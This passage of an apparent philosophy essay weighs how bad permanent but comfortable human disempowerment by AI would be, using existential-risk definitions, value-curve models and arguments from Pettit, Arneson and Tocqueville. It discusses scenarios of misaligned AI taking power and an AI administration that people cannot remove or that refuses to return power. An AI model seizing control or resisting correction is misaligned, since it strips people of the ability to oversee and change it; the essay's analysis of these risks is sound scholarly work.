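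Although dictatorships have often become unstable when the dictator died, a comfortable society can become more stable as its citizens die, because fewer people each year remember an election that mattered. MacAskill describes a more extreme version in which rulers design the preferences of future citizens, most of whom are AI systems. These rulers would not need secret police, because they would know that nobody would ever rebel.

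The loss could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, point out that very small risks add up when AI makes many decisions. If a government's AI systems make 10,000 important decisions a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing something irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible outcome is about 10% a year and 63% over ten years. This calculation assumes the decisions are independent, and nobody has measured the risk of a single decision. But it shows how officials could approve every decision as safe and still lose their ability to change course.

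The greatest threat to such an arrangement might be a failure to provide the welfare. If payments stopped for a month, many contented people might suddenly want change, and the AI systems would look less reliable than human government. If such a failure happened once every 200 years and gave people a 10% chance of regaining influence, the annual chance of regaining it, h, would be at least about 0.05%. People would then have about a 39% chance of regaining influence within 1,000 years and more than a 99% chance within 10,000, unless the AI systems learned to prevent all such failures.

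## How much long-term value would be lost

People could lose their influence permanently and still live well for millions of years. How bad that would be depends on what they would otherwise have achieved. The loss may seem small to someone who cares mainly about life on Earth, but almost as large as the loss from extinction to someone who also cares about all the stars that people might have settled.

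### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk. His widely used definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers any risk that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. He sorts the possible outcomes into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

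- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects, which later events ruin.

If the whole world permanently lived like the country whose ministers could not move electricity from data centres to housing, the closest of Bostrom's classes would be flawed realisation, because AI would have developed the technology but people could not decide what to use it for. This class includes civilisations that achieve only a small part of the value their technology allows. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines without conscious experience have replaced people, so nobody is there to enjoy it. This prosperous world is a less obvious case, because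 billions of people would enjoy it. It would be "dismally" flawed only if what they had was very little compared with what they had lost.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, describes a similar case in which a misaligned AI takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans much as people have conserved giant pandas. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe even though the species survives. If the AI filled the rest of the universe with something wonderful, the outcome might not count as one.

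*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) classifies catastrophes by the outcome that becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. It divides these dystopias according to who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants it but people cannot coordinate to change it, which could happen if competition gradually replaced human decisions. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes it on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, most people want it, but they are mistaken and the world falls far short of what they could have had. A society whose citizens would never dismiss their AI guardian might be a desired dystopia, so their approval would not show that little value had been lost.

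A prosperous world is hard to classify under Ord's wording. Few people would call a world of healthy, contented families "terrible", and it has "little or no value" only when compared with everything humanity could have achieved.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. The definition is meant to cover cases in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and people have only a slight chance of escaping. If people did escape, their potential would not have been permanently destroyed, but the takeover would still clearly have been the kind of event to avoid.

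Suppose, for illustration, that a future under human direction is worth 100 and permanent, comfortable disempowerment is worth 5. While people have an 80% chance of keeping control, the expected value is 81. If they lose control but have a 30% chance of regaining it, the expected value falls to 33.5, a loss of 59%. If that chance later disappears, the value falls to 5, a further loss of 85%. Each of these losses would be an existential catastrophe. If people regained control instead, that would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

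If comfortable disempowerment is worth 70 instead of 5, losing control reduces the expected value from 94 to 79. Most people would probably not call that 16% loss a large fraction. The definition therefore works well under uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how good each future is.

Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that definitions of existential catastrophe based on potential and on expected value are equivalent if "potential" is interpreted in the best way, though she says her argument is not watertight. If she is right, choosing a definition matters less than judging how valuable the possible futures are. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that the standard argument about AI seeking power needs a separate premise that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, which someone could reject while accepting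 the rest of the argument.

### Value as the area under a curve

A trajectory change is a lasting change in how well the long-term future goes, whether or not anyone dies. The philosopher Nick Beckstead developed the idea in his 2013 thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. A civilisation's development is like a path through many dimensions, such as technology and wisdom, and some events permanently move the civilisation onto another path.

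Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, replaces these dimensions with a single curve. Its height v(t) is the value of humanity at time t, for example the total happiness minus suffering that year. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ,

where the integral runs from now until humanity's end, τ is the number of years in between, and v̄ is the average height. This requires value to be something that one can at least roughly add up, and it requires each part of the value to belong to a particular time. The curve leaves out moral considerations that are not about value, such as unbreakable rules.

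Extinction would make the curve of value over time drop to zero and stay there. Under comfortable disempowerment, the curve would rise steeply as AI cures diseases and makes people rich, then level off once people have got all they can from the resources left to them. Under human direction, it may rise just as fast at first and then keep rising as people settle other stars and work out better ways to live.

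To compare the areas, set today's height at 1 and suppose humanity could last a million years. Extinction after 50 years gives an area of about 50. Comfortable disempowerment at a height of 10 gives about 10 million. Human direction, with a height that reaches 1,000 after the first few thousand years, gives about 1 billion. Comfortable disempowerment is then 200,000 times as valuable as extinction, but loses 99% of the value possible under human direction. Whether it seems like a lucky escape or a catastrophe could reasonably depend on which of the other two futures someone had expected.

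Comfortable disempowerment and human direction might look the same for the first century, so rising living standards would not show which one society was following. Disempowerment might even look better for a while if AI governed well. People in charge of their own future could also start a war that ended it, so a fair comparison would average over everything they might do rather than consider only their best possible future.

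Ord points out that a future can be valuable because it is long or because each moment is much better than today, and that these two factors multiply. Either factor could be a billion or more. Comfortable disempowerment might preserve most of the future's length but lose most of the improvement in each moment.

### Four ways to change the curve

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes four idealised changes to that trajectory. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, these changes affect the total value approximately as follows, where v₀ is the trajectory's height now, v_τ is its height at the end, and g is a multiplier.

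| Change | What happens | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens d years earlier | (v_τ − v₀) × d |
| Speed-up | Progress runs g times as fast | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × τ |
| Gain | The curve rises by the same amount b at every moment | b × τ |
| Enhancement | The height at every moment is g times as great | (g − 1) × v̄ × τ |

A permanent loss of influence is close to the reverse of an enhancement. If it leaves people with 1% of the value they would otherwise have had at every moment, g is 0.01 and the future loses 99% of its value. This loss grows with the length of the future. The value of an advancement does not, because reaching a better world ten years early replaces ten years at today's level with ten years at the final level.

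The same formula gives the loss from a delay. In the example with an area of 1 billion, postponing all progress by 1,000 years loses about 1 million, or 0.1% of the total. A permanent 5% reduction in value loses 50 million. If the delay also postponed humanity's end by 1,000 years, for example because humanity's own technology would cause that end, the total would increase slightly.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov uses similar reasoning to argue that most debates about when to build AGI are on the wrong timescale. He thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years to build it and still get far more than AI systems would leave us if we built them within ten. Another disaster might happen first, but he replies that people would cause almost all such disasters, and that a civilisation able to stop AI development for so long could probably prevent them too. This reply needs more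 support, because inspecting large data centres might be much easier than stopping every small group that could make a deadly virus. Everyone now alive would also miss the medicine that AI might have developed. Nesov acknowledges this loss but gives the long future much more weight.

### Keeping a tiny share of the universe

Nesov writes that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, a figure he takes from the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. Humanity is the only known claimant to these galaxies. If it creates AI systems that outcompete it, those systems could take nearly all of the galaxies and leave people a tiny share.

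Nesov thinks the quality of whatever people kept would suffer almost no loss. They would lose matter and energy, which even a superintelligence cannot create. No person could grow into a mind as powerful as the AI systems in charge, because that might take all the matter around a star. In the very distant future, as energy ran out everywhere, people's smaller reserve would also force them to shrink their civilisation or end it sooner.

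Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean all minds that develop from present civilisation and that present civilisation would endorse on reflection. These include digital minds and minds that were never human, so losing billions of galaxies could matter even though biological humans might have little use for them. He excludes AI systems with alien values unless humanity's descendants would come to regard those systems as a good part of their own future.

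The share of possible value that people would keep depends on how value increases with resources. Ord says the Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets. If every reachable galaxy has 100 billion, those galaxies contain 4 × 10²⁰ planets. The table shows the percentage of the maximum value that people would keep if they had one planet or one galaxy, assuming the AI systems produced nothing of value with the rest.

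| How value increases with the number of planets | People keep one planet | People keep one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Less than a billionth of a billionth of 1% | 0.000000025% |
| With the square root | 0.000000005% | 0.0016% |
| With the logarithm of one plus the number | 1.5% | 53% |
| Up to a ceiling at one planet | 100% | 100% |

In both the square root and logarithm rows, additional resources add less and less value, but the results are very different. The logarithm's result also depends on the unit. If it counted galaxies instead of planets, keeping one galaxy would preserve about 3% of the value instead of 53%. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't determine whether comfortable disempowerment loses almost all of the value or about half.

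### Arguments for and against a ceiling

Someone who thinks that a happy life adds the same value however many others exist will choose the first row. The last row is closer to common sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion very happy people at any one time, with hardly any suffering and the freedom to do almost anything that does not harm others. The paper rejects trading a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction in the near future. If value were proportional to resources, the chance of a large enough civilisation would justify that gamble.

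A comfortable but powerless humanity might come close to this utopia. If it did, and if value has a low upper limit, most of the loss would be whatever value self-government has in itself.

However, a ceiling on the total value of the universe has strange implications. How much good people can do today would depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived and whether happy aliens exist, though neither seems relevant. If there are many alien civilisations, anything people do adds only a little to a large total. Over such a small range, even a curve that is levelling off is almost straight, so value would again increase roughly in proportion to resources.

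Capping the value of each moment avoids some of these problems and fits Ord's framework, but the length of the future still matters. He estimates that Earth will be habitable for about a billion more years, while people who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long. People confined to Earth could therefore lose 99.9% of the value, even if one planet is enough to reach the cap at any moment. They would avoid this loss only if the AI systems moved them or kept Earth habitable.

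The lost galaxies matter much less on other views of value. Thorstad denies that a future without humanity would be catastrophic, partly because creating additional happy people may not make the world better. If that is right, nobody is made worse off when trillions of people never exist. The argument is even more convincing when the people who do exist live well.

### What AI systems would do with the rest

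The table assumes that everything outside humanity's share is worthless, but AI systems might create something valuable there. If value is proportional to resources, the loss from disempowerment is

L = u − [s × h + (1 − s) × a].

Here s is the fraction of resources people keep, h is the value they get from each unit they keep, and a is the value the AI systems get from each unit of the rest. The last variable, u, is the average value people would have got from each unit if they had directed all the resources.

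If s is one in 4 billion, the term with h almost disappears and the loss is very close to u − a. Uncomfortably, how well people live hardly affects the total, which depends almost entirely on whether people would have used the universe better than the AI systems do.

For example, suppose the best possible use is worth 100 and people would probably achieve 20. If AI systems fill space with factories that have no experiences and produce nothing of value, a is 0 and the loss is 20. If they create minds with lives worth 50, disempowerment increases total value by 30. If they create suffering worth −10, the loss is 30. Thorstad mentions that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous than people are. Bostrom gives the example of unconscious machines, whose civilisation could be equally impressive but worth nothing. Nobody yet knows how to tell which of these an AI civilisation would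 be.

If value has a low ceiling, people's comfort matters much more, but the AI systems' behaviour could still outweigh it. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if good things stop adding value beyond a certain point, bad things probably keep making the world worse. Making a world of extreme suffering ten times as large seems to make it about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so AI systems that filled even a small part of them with suffering could do far more harm than a happy Earth could offset. The paper uses this as an objection to ceilings on value, because if even a one in 10²² chance of the worst future could outweigh every good one, human survival might be bad on average.

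### Whether people would have used their influence well

People might not achieve much with the universe either. One argument for optimism is that selfish desires are easier to satisfy than moral ones. Someone with a thousand houses gains little from another, but can always help one more person. We can write their preferences as U = f(x) + g(y), where the benefit f from spending x on themselves levels off, while the benefit g from spending y on moral goals keeps rising. So in a rich enough civilisation, even people with weak moral motives would spend nearly everything on moral goals.

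*Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to doubt this. Some selfish desires never level off, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest, they will compete without limit. Moral goals can also be wrong, and a very rich civilisation might spend most of its resources on temples to its god. People might even avoid arguments that could change their minds, to keep their present aims.

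The answer matters more if the best uses of resources are enormously better than ordinary ones. The paper calls this "extremity of the best" and defines it as other likely good uses having, on average, less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, which suggests a narrower range. The paper takes no position, and these reports about human feelings are weak evidence about what minds in the far future could experience.

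If extremity of the best is true, a future under human direction would also be nearly worthless compared with the best one, unless somebody pursued the best uses. Losing human control would then matter mainly because it removed the chance that somebody would. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, examines whether most people would aim at what is good after AGI, and whether those who did could get a mostly great future by trading with those who did not. For example, a group that valued only its own star system might give up distant galaxies in return for help at home. Such trades would be possible only if people still had something to offer.

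Shared human influence has some advantage over rule by AI systems with unknown goals, because some people already care about other beings and others could learn to. This argument gives much less support to rule by a single dictator, who might never change his mind. It also fails if the AI systems are better than people at recognising what is valuable and acting on it. Anyone confident that human control would be worth astronomically more than AI control needs reasons to expect people to do well, in addition to a count of the galaxies at stake.

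### Partial losses

Many people who care about the long-term future treat existential catastrophe as all or nothing. Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this works as a sole priority only if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless, an assumption it calls Dichotomy.

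A low ceiling on value would support Dichotomy, because almost any surviving civilisation would reach it. Extremity of the best would also support Dichotomy, because anything less than the best would be almost worthless. Bostrom gave another reason, which is that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. The paper compares this to a planet whose gravity captures anything that comes close enough. It objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. If the tendency towards the best path were strong enough to affect AI systems too, they would also end up doing what is best, and humanity's loss of control would matter much less.

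The paper's most convincing objection to Dichotomy is that different groups might divide up space. Even if only the best uses of space have much value, the future's total value would then depend on the share held by people who pursue those uses, which could be 3%, 30% or anything in between. Uncertainty also weakens Dichotomy, because someone who gives some weight to an all-or-nothing view and some to a view with many intermediate futures should usually expect a mixture of the two, unless the all-or-nothing view also makes the best futures far more valuable.

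To show what Maxipok misses, the paper divides the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people do avoid one. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. In the paper's example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. If K₀ is 100, preventing extinction adds 1 to the expected value of the future, and authoritarian rule subtracts 5. Under maxipok, the government would still be the better choice because it raises P.

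This matters for disempowerment because people might lose only some of their influence. A treaty that raised humanity's permanent share of space from 1% to 10% would not change the risk of extinction, and someone might call the outcome an existential catastrophe with or without it. Yet if value is proportional to resources and people would use theirs well, the treaty would add nine percentage points of the maximum possible value. If value stops increasing once people have one planet's resources, the treaty would add none.

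Defenders of Maxipok can reply that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so a few cases where following it would be a mistake do not refute it. They can also argue that most permanent changes for the worse would remove more than 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. That may be true if humans keep only a tiny share, but the argument does not cover a world in which they keep half.

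If thousands of groups with different values shared outer space, their good and bad choices might also average out. Most futures in which civilisation survived would then be about equally valuable, so preventing extinction would again be the main way to improve the long-term future. This reply is weaker if a few AI companies or countries decide how to divide space, because one group's values could determine what happens to a large part of it.

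Finally, Maxipok may be easier to agree on. Rival governments can all oppose human extinction, but they are much less likely to agree on whose values should shape the future or how to divide space. This is a practical reason to begin with extinction, though it doesn't make the other losses smaller. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes working on any event if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. By that standard, an agreement on how people and AI systems will share resources could deserve attention even if everyone expects humanity to survive.

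## Whether self-government matters if people live well

If one comfortable planet is about as good as a future can get, people lose little if AI systems take the rest of the universe. Losing their say in how that planet is run would then be bad for them only if they need that say to keep living well, or if governing themselves is part of living well.

### The case that little is lost

Beren, who doubts that owning capital would preserve people's influence, argues in a later essay that losing that influence might make little difference to most people, because they have almost none now. For example, a warehouse worker in a district where the same party always wins has never changed a result with her vote. If she quit, someone much like her would do the job. Her shopping doesn't change any prices, and software she doesn't understand picks most of what she watches. Nobody asked her whether she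 wanted smartphones, or whether her last employer should move abroad. She has some influence over her children's beliefs and less over her grandchildren's.

In Beren's view, most people in her position are reasonably happy anyway. They find meaning in their families, work and hobbies, and don't want to steer civilisation. If AI systems replaced the distant bankers, officials and engineers whose decisions shape her life, she might hardly notice. Even powerful people usually influence only one part of society. A technology billionaire, for example, may decide which products exist but has little effect on the wider culture.

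Her life might also get much better. She could stop working, and AI officials might serve her better than human ones do. Beren adds that the descendants of aristocrats have lost their families' power but no longer risk dying of smallpox, and he doubts that many people would choose the power over the protection. He accepts that disempowerment would be very bad for humanity as a whole, but claims that few individuals would feel the loss.

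Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, gives a moral argument for this conclusion. He is an instrumentalist, which means he thinks a society should have whichever feasible system of government produces the best results, judged impartially. He supports democracy because he expects it to produce the best results in most modern conditions. But that support depends on how well the alternatives would work, and an AI government might work much better than any dictatorship or council of experts has.

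In one of Arneson's examples, five strangers in danger high on a mountain have to rope themselves together and agree on a route. Three are experienced climbers and two are beginners. The beginners ask for an equal vote because the decisions affect everyone equally. The experienced climbers refuse, and Arneson sides with them. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes the decision worse and seriously harms others. He would say the same if the mountain were so high that the group spent the rest of their lives descending it. He allows that the beginners could leave the rope and go their own way, so the experienced climbers aren't refusing them a vote to protect them from themselves.

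Political decisions also have high stakes. If human ministers' mistakes would kill 10,000 more people a year than an AI government's, voters who kept the ministers because they liked having a say would be imposing those deaths on others. Anyone who still thinks people should govern themselves in that case has to explain why self-government is valuable enough to outweigh the deaths.

### A provider that people cannot correct

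Someone who cares only about how well people live may still want them to keep their influence over society, because their welfare may depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry cites the economist Amartya Sen, who found that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His explanation is that politicians who face elections and critical newspapers have a reason to respond when poor people go hungry.

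A well-designed AI administration might keep people fed without the pressure of elections. But people who cannot remove it depend on that design staying good. Suppose a year of life under human self-government, with all its mistakes, is worth 80, and a year under a good AI administration is worth 100. Each year, the administration has a small chance of permanently changing for the worse, after which a year is worth 20. The table shows the average value of a year over the first century.

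| Yearly chance that the administration goes wrong | People cannot remove it | People can return to self-government |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 93 |
| 0.1% | 96 | 99 |

At 1%, people would have done better governing themselves than accepting an administration they could not remove. At 0.1%, that administration beats self-government over a century, but its average falls to about 71 over 1,000 years. An arrangement has to be more reliable if it lasts longer. These values are invented, but they show how the power to remove a government can be worth a lot to people who never use it.

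The administration could also make mistakes about what people need. The philosopher John Dewey argued that experts need ordinary people to tell them where the problems are. People can do this without elections. Arneson imagines a one-party state in which people cannot vote but can speak freely, organise and petition the government. An AI administration could consult people even more thoroughly by talking to every citizen each week. It would then know what they wanted, but they could not make it act on what they said.

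This reply gives people a strong reason to keep some means of correction, but it would be much weaker if engineers could show that an AI administration would stay reliable. It also doesn't require ordinary citizens to do the correcting. A second AI system with the power to replace the first might protect people just as well, though they would then depend on the second.

### Living under a kind master

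Some philosophers think that people whose society was run by AI would be wronged even if the AI never failed them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defends a view that goes back to ancient Rome. One agent dominates another if it can interfere, more or less at will, in important choices such as what the other person says or where they live. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. An employer who could fire staff for their political opinions may let them say whatever they like, but on this view the staff are not free, because they speak with the employer's permission.

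In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit gives an example from the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed printed paper in the American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes. Many colonists objected to the declaration even though it cost them nothing. IEET's *Freedom* describes another of his examples, taken from Mary Wollstonecraft, in which wives who are legally subject to their husbands flatter them to keep them kind. People who depend on an AI administration's goodwill might likewise avoid criticising it, even if it had never punished anyone.

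An administration can dominate people even if it is not human. Pettit counts any system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying conditions, guided by its own representation of its surroundings. He adds that an agent must know it has the power to interfere. An AI system that runs a country would probably meet both conditions.

Pettit's objection is weaker if people lose their influence gradually, because there may be no master. Thousands of AI-run firms and agencies might each respond to competition, with none able to decide how society develops. Pettit argues that people are dominated only if some agent already has the power, not merely because separate agents might one day unite against them. An agency that could stop a family's only income at will would dominate that family, but his theory does not explain what is wrong with a society that nobody directs.

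Arneson questions whether domination is bad in itself. He imagines a troll under a bridge who could stop anyone from crossing. The troll is completely committed to leaving people alone, and everyone knows it. By Pettit's definition, the troll dominates everyone who crosses. Yet they have no reason to fear him, and he might feel insulted if they bowed. Arneson also argues that a government with unchecked power could be worth accepting if it never abused that power and it alone stopped people from bullying one another.

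The troll example is persuasive partly because it removes doubt about what the troll will do. Nobody can be that confident about a real administration, so people who fear a kind master probably fear mostly that it will change, which is the problem of correction again. But even a slaveholder who would never interfere with a slave wrongs him by refusing to free him. An AI administration would be more like the slaveholder than the troll if people asked for power back and it refused, even though it could return it safely.

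The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds instead that the basic wrong is being another person's inferior. He thinks only natural persons can be someone's superior, because it makes no sense to rank an individual below an organisation. On this view, people ruled by a small group using AI would clearly be its inferiors, but nobody would be below anyone else if an AI administration that no human controlled ruled everyone alike. Arneson notes that Kolodny's ideal of social equality allows citizens to have no influence, provided that none of them has any. Kolodny grants that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable too, but he considers inferiority worse.

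Several of the best-known arguments for democracy are also about how people should treat one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that anyone who wants to arrange society their own way is in effect asking to be dictator, and that an equal vote is a fair compromise between such people. An impartial AI administration might also be a fair compromise. Valentini argues that whether democracy is valuable in itself or only for its results depends on the circumstances, and that the reasons to support it today are mainly intrinsic. Those reasons might not apply in a society where no person rules another.

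### Small shares of a large power

Beren is right that the warehouse worker has almost no influence alone, but she and her fellow citizens may still have influence together. After African Americans in the South regained the vote in 1965, they obtained many more benefits from the state than before, according to research cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Yet hardly any of them could have pointed to a benefit that their own vote had secured. Likewise, the Austrians who voted to keep a finished nuclear power station closed succeeded together, though hardly any of them could have said that their own vote decided the result.

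A small chance of changing a result can also matter a lot if the result affects many people. In an election with a million voters, the better government might be worth $500 to each of them. If one vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election, it is worth a twentieth of a cent to the person who casts it, but $500 to the voters as a group. Beren counts only how much people can change their own circumstances, so he leaves out most of their influence, which is on other people.

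If AI systems took over society's decisions, each person would lose only a little influence, but people together would lose the ability to remove a government or forbid a technology. That loss would affect even a warehouse worker who had never voted, because governments and employers now treat her better than they would if people like her could not act together.

One objection is that giving the people power over the state creates another master, since the majority could turn on any individual. Pettit answers that voters are like a team of lifeguards with a few prepared responses, such as voting a government out or challenging a law in court. These are enough to restrain a government, but voters cannot make whatever plans they like, as an organisation could, so they cannot run a campaign against one citizen.

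This answer is less convincing where the same group always wins. Arneson describes Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a stable Protestant majority could use democratic procedures to keep Catholics in a lower position. Catholics there would have had less to lose than Protestants from an impartial AI government, and might have gained from one. The same is true of people in today's dictatorships. Beren's argument is strongest for them, because they have never had a share of the power that would disappear.

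He also doubts that societies control much, even when people act together. Many governments seem unable to change their birth rates or house prices, and values have always changed in ways that earlier generations didn't choose. So people would be losing a weak and unreliable form of control, though one they could strengthen while they still had it.

### What becomes of people who are only looked after

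Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy In America*, gave the classic description of a people who are well cared for but no longer govern themselves. Writing in 1840, he feared that democratic nations might develop a new kind of despotism that would "degrade men without tormenting them". An enormous, mild and protective power would stand above a crowd of people absorbed in small pleasures. It would keep them safe, supply what they needed, manage their main affairs and direct their industry. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, it would try to keep them in childhood permanently.

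Tocqueville thought a government that acted as its people's guardian would rarely force anyone to do anything. It would cover society with small, complicated rules that constantly held people back, until even the most energetic stopped trying. They would care about their families and friends but hardly notice their fellow citizens. Elections wouldn't solve this, because people would give up their dependence just long enough to choose a master, and take comfort in having chosen their own guardians. Over time they would lose the ability to think and act for themselves, and so to choose well. He still considered an elected power of this kind far better than one that answered to nobody.

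Part of Tocqueville's account supports the defenders of a comfortable future. He suspected that freedom matters more in small affairs than in great ones, because daily obedience breaks people's will, though he doubted they could be sure of keeping one kind of freedom without the other. If an AI administration made all the decisions about energy, war and land but left people free to build, trade, worship and argue as they liked, it would avoid much of the damage he feared.

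Generous welfare doesn't seem to make people passive by itself, either. More than 80% of eligible voters took part in the 2022 elections in Denmark and Sweden, both of which have large welfare states. But Danes and Swedes still govern themselves, so their turnout doesn't show what people would do if voting no longer affected anything.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in government improves people because they have to listen to others, give reasons and consider interests besides their own. The political philosopher Jason Brennan finds little evidence for this and thinks politics often makes people worse, because they reason to defend their own side. Arneson replies that such evidence can't settle how the same people would turn out under another system, which is what matters. Mill's argument therefore gives a reason to worry that people would be worse without self-government,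 but doesn't prove it. People might also learn to listen and compromise by running a theatre or a sports league.

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher makes the broader claim that robots will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents. A moral agent acts and takes responsibility for the results, while a moral patient is someone whom others can treat well or badly. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a patient. If machines took over flood defence, for example, residents who once filled sandbags and decided which streets to save might wait indoors. They would be safer, but nobody could thank or blame them for how the flood was handled.

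In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies that this argument assumes, without enough support, that AI will otherwise be friendly and that most people will rely on it too much. In a future where people live well, the first assumption is true by definition. The second is much less certain. People still run marathons although cars are faster, and many might insist on raising their own children or caring for a sick friend. But they can do these things without anyone's permission, whereas even a person of strong character cannot decide a country's energy policy alone.

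Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what could give people a purpose in a "solved world", where technology can do anything people need done. Losing their jobs would be the smaller problem, because people could turn to leisure. But if a pill kept them fit and a machine could teach their children better than they could, much of their leisure might seem pointless too. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do by using clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. They could also take part in traditions and relationships in which it matters who does something.

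Individual freedom could replace much of what people now get from work and politics. Someone with no say over society could still spend forty years learning the cello, and the skill would be real. A village could elect a council for the pleasure of debating, but if the AI administration could overrule it at any time, the councillors would only be pretending to govern. Part of the value of self-government, like that of keeping a promise, depends on who does it. An AI could write better laws than people can, but people would not have made those laws themselves. If that matters, then even after AI had solved society's practical problems, self-government would be one of the few remaining purposes that were not artificial, and people would have more time for it than ever.

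### Three guardians

How much these arguments matter depends on the terms on which people accept a guardian. In a hypothetical example, three countries have each been governed well by an AI guardian for a century.

In the first country, citizens vote every five years on whether to keep the guardian. They have always kept it, but a vote against it would take effect, and enough people know how to run the country without it. The citizens have therefore delegated control rather than lost it. Instrumentalists should be happy with this, since people get the guardian's good results and can remove it if the results get worse.

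Pettit would also ask what the guardian could do between votes. He distinguishes three powers a state might have: to stop people from leaving, to treat similar people differently, and to choose whatever laws it likes. The vote mainly limits the third. If the guardian could cut off one critic's income, it would dominate her even though the majority could dismiss it, so she would also need protection from independent courts. His test is whether someone who dislikes a decision, such as building a prison near her home, has good reason to think it was tough luck rather than ill will. Tocqueville's worry is harder to answer. After a hundred years of choosing the same guardian, citizens might no longer be able to judge it, and the right to dismiss it would then protect them much less.

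In the second country, nobody can dismiss the guardian. The mountaineering example supports this arrangement less than it first seems to, because the experienced climbers had a record of leading people to safety, while no guardian could have a record of ruling well permanently. The beginners could also leave. A guardian that let unhappy citizens move to land where they governed themselves would be much easier to justify than one that ruled everywhere.

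Instrumentalists can also argue against making any guardian permanent. The best system of government changes with circumstances, so people should normally keep the ability to replace the one they have. An exception would be a task that only an irremovable guardian could do well, such as enforcing a ban on nuclear weapons that a future demagogue might try to lift. That could justify an irremovable guardian limited to that task, but not one that also ran the schools and divided up the land.

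In the third country, 80% of citizens chose the guardian in a fair referendum and made the choice permanent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think a people's right to govern itself includes the right to set up undemocratic institutions, and John Locke thought a majority could choose a monarchy. Others hold that a majority cannot vote away some members' democratic rights, because that would fail to treat them as equals. This complaint is open to the 20% who voted against the guardian, but not to those who voted for it. Mill, however, argued in *On Liberty* that even a willing person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up.

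People born after the referendum have a stronger complaint, because nobody asked them. Every generation leaves its successors with debts, borders and constitutions, but later voters can usually change these. Unless medicine had greatly extended lives, almost everyone who voted would be dead after a century. Their descendants would be in the same position as people in the second country, whose guardian may never have asked anyone. A new vote in each generation would solve this, if the guardian hadn't shaped what voters wanted.

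Those who chose the guardian could reply that rejecting it would also have committed their descendants to the wars and mistakes of human government. This is true, but descendants who inherited a badly governed democracy could still appoint a guardian, while those who inherited a permanent guardian could not return to self-government.

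## Proposals for keeping human influence

Most proposals for preventing disempowerment try to preserve an effective vote and people able to govern without AI, the two things that protected the country with a removable guardian. It helps to ask whether each proposal gives people influence or only income, and whether it would still work once nobody needed human labour.

The right to strike gives workers influence, but only while employers need them. A pension could support people in a fully automated economy, but it wouldn't let them change how that economy develops. Voting would let them do so even when employers no longer need them, provided that officials and machines carry out the result.

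### Measuring who decides

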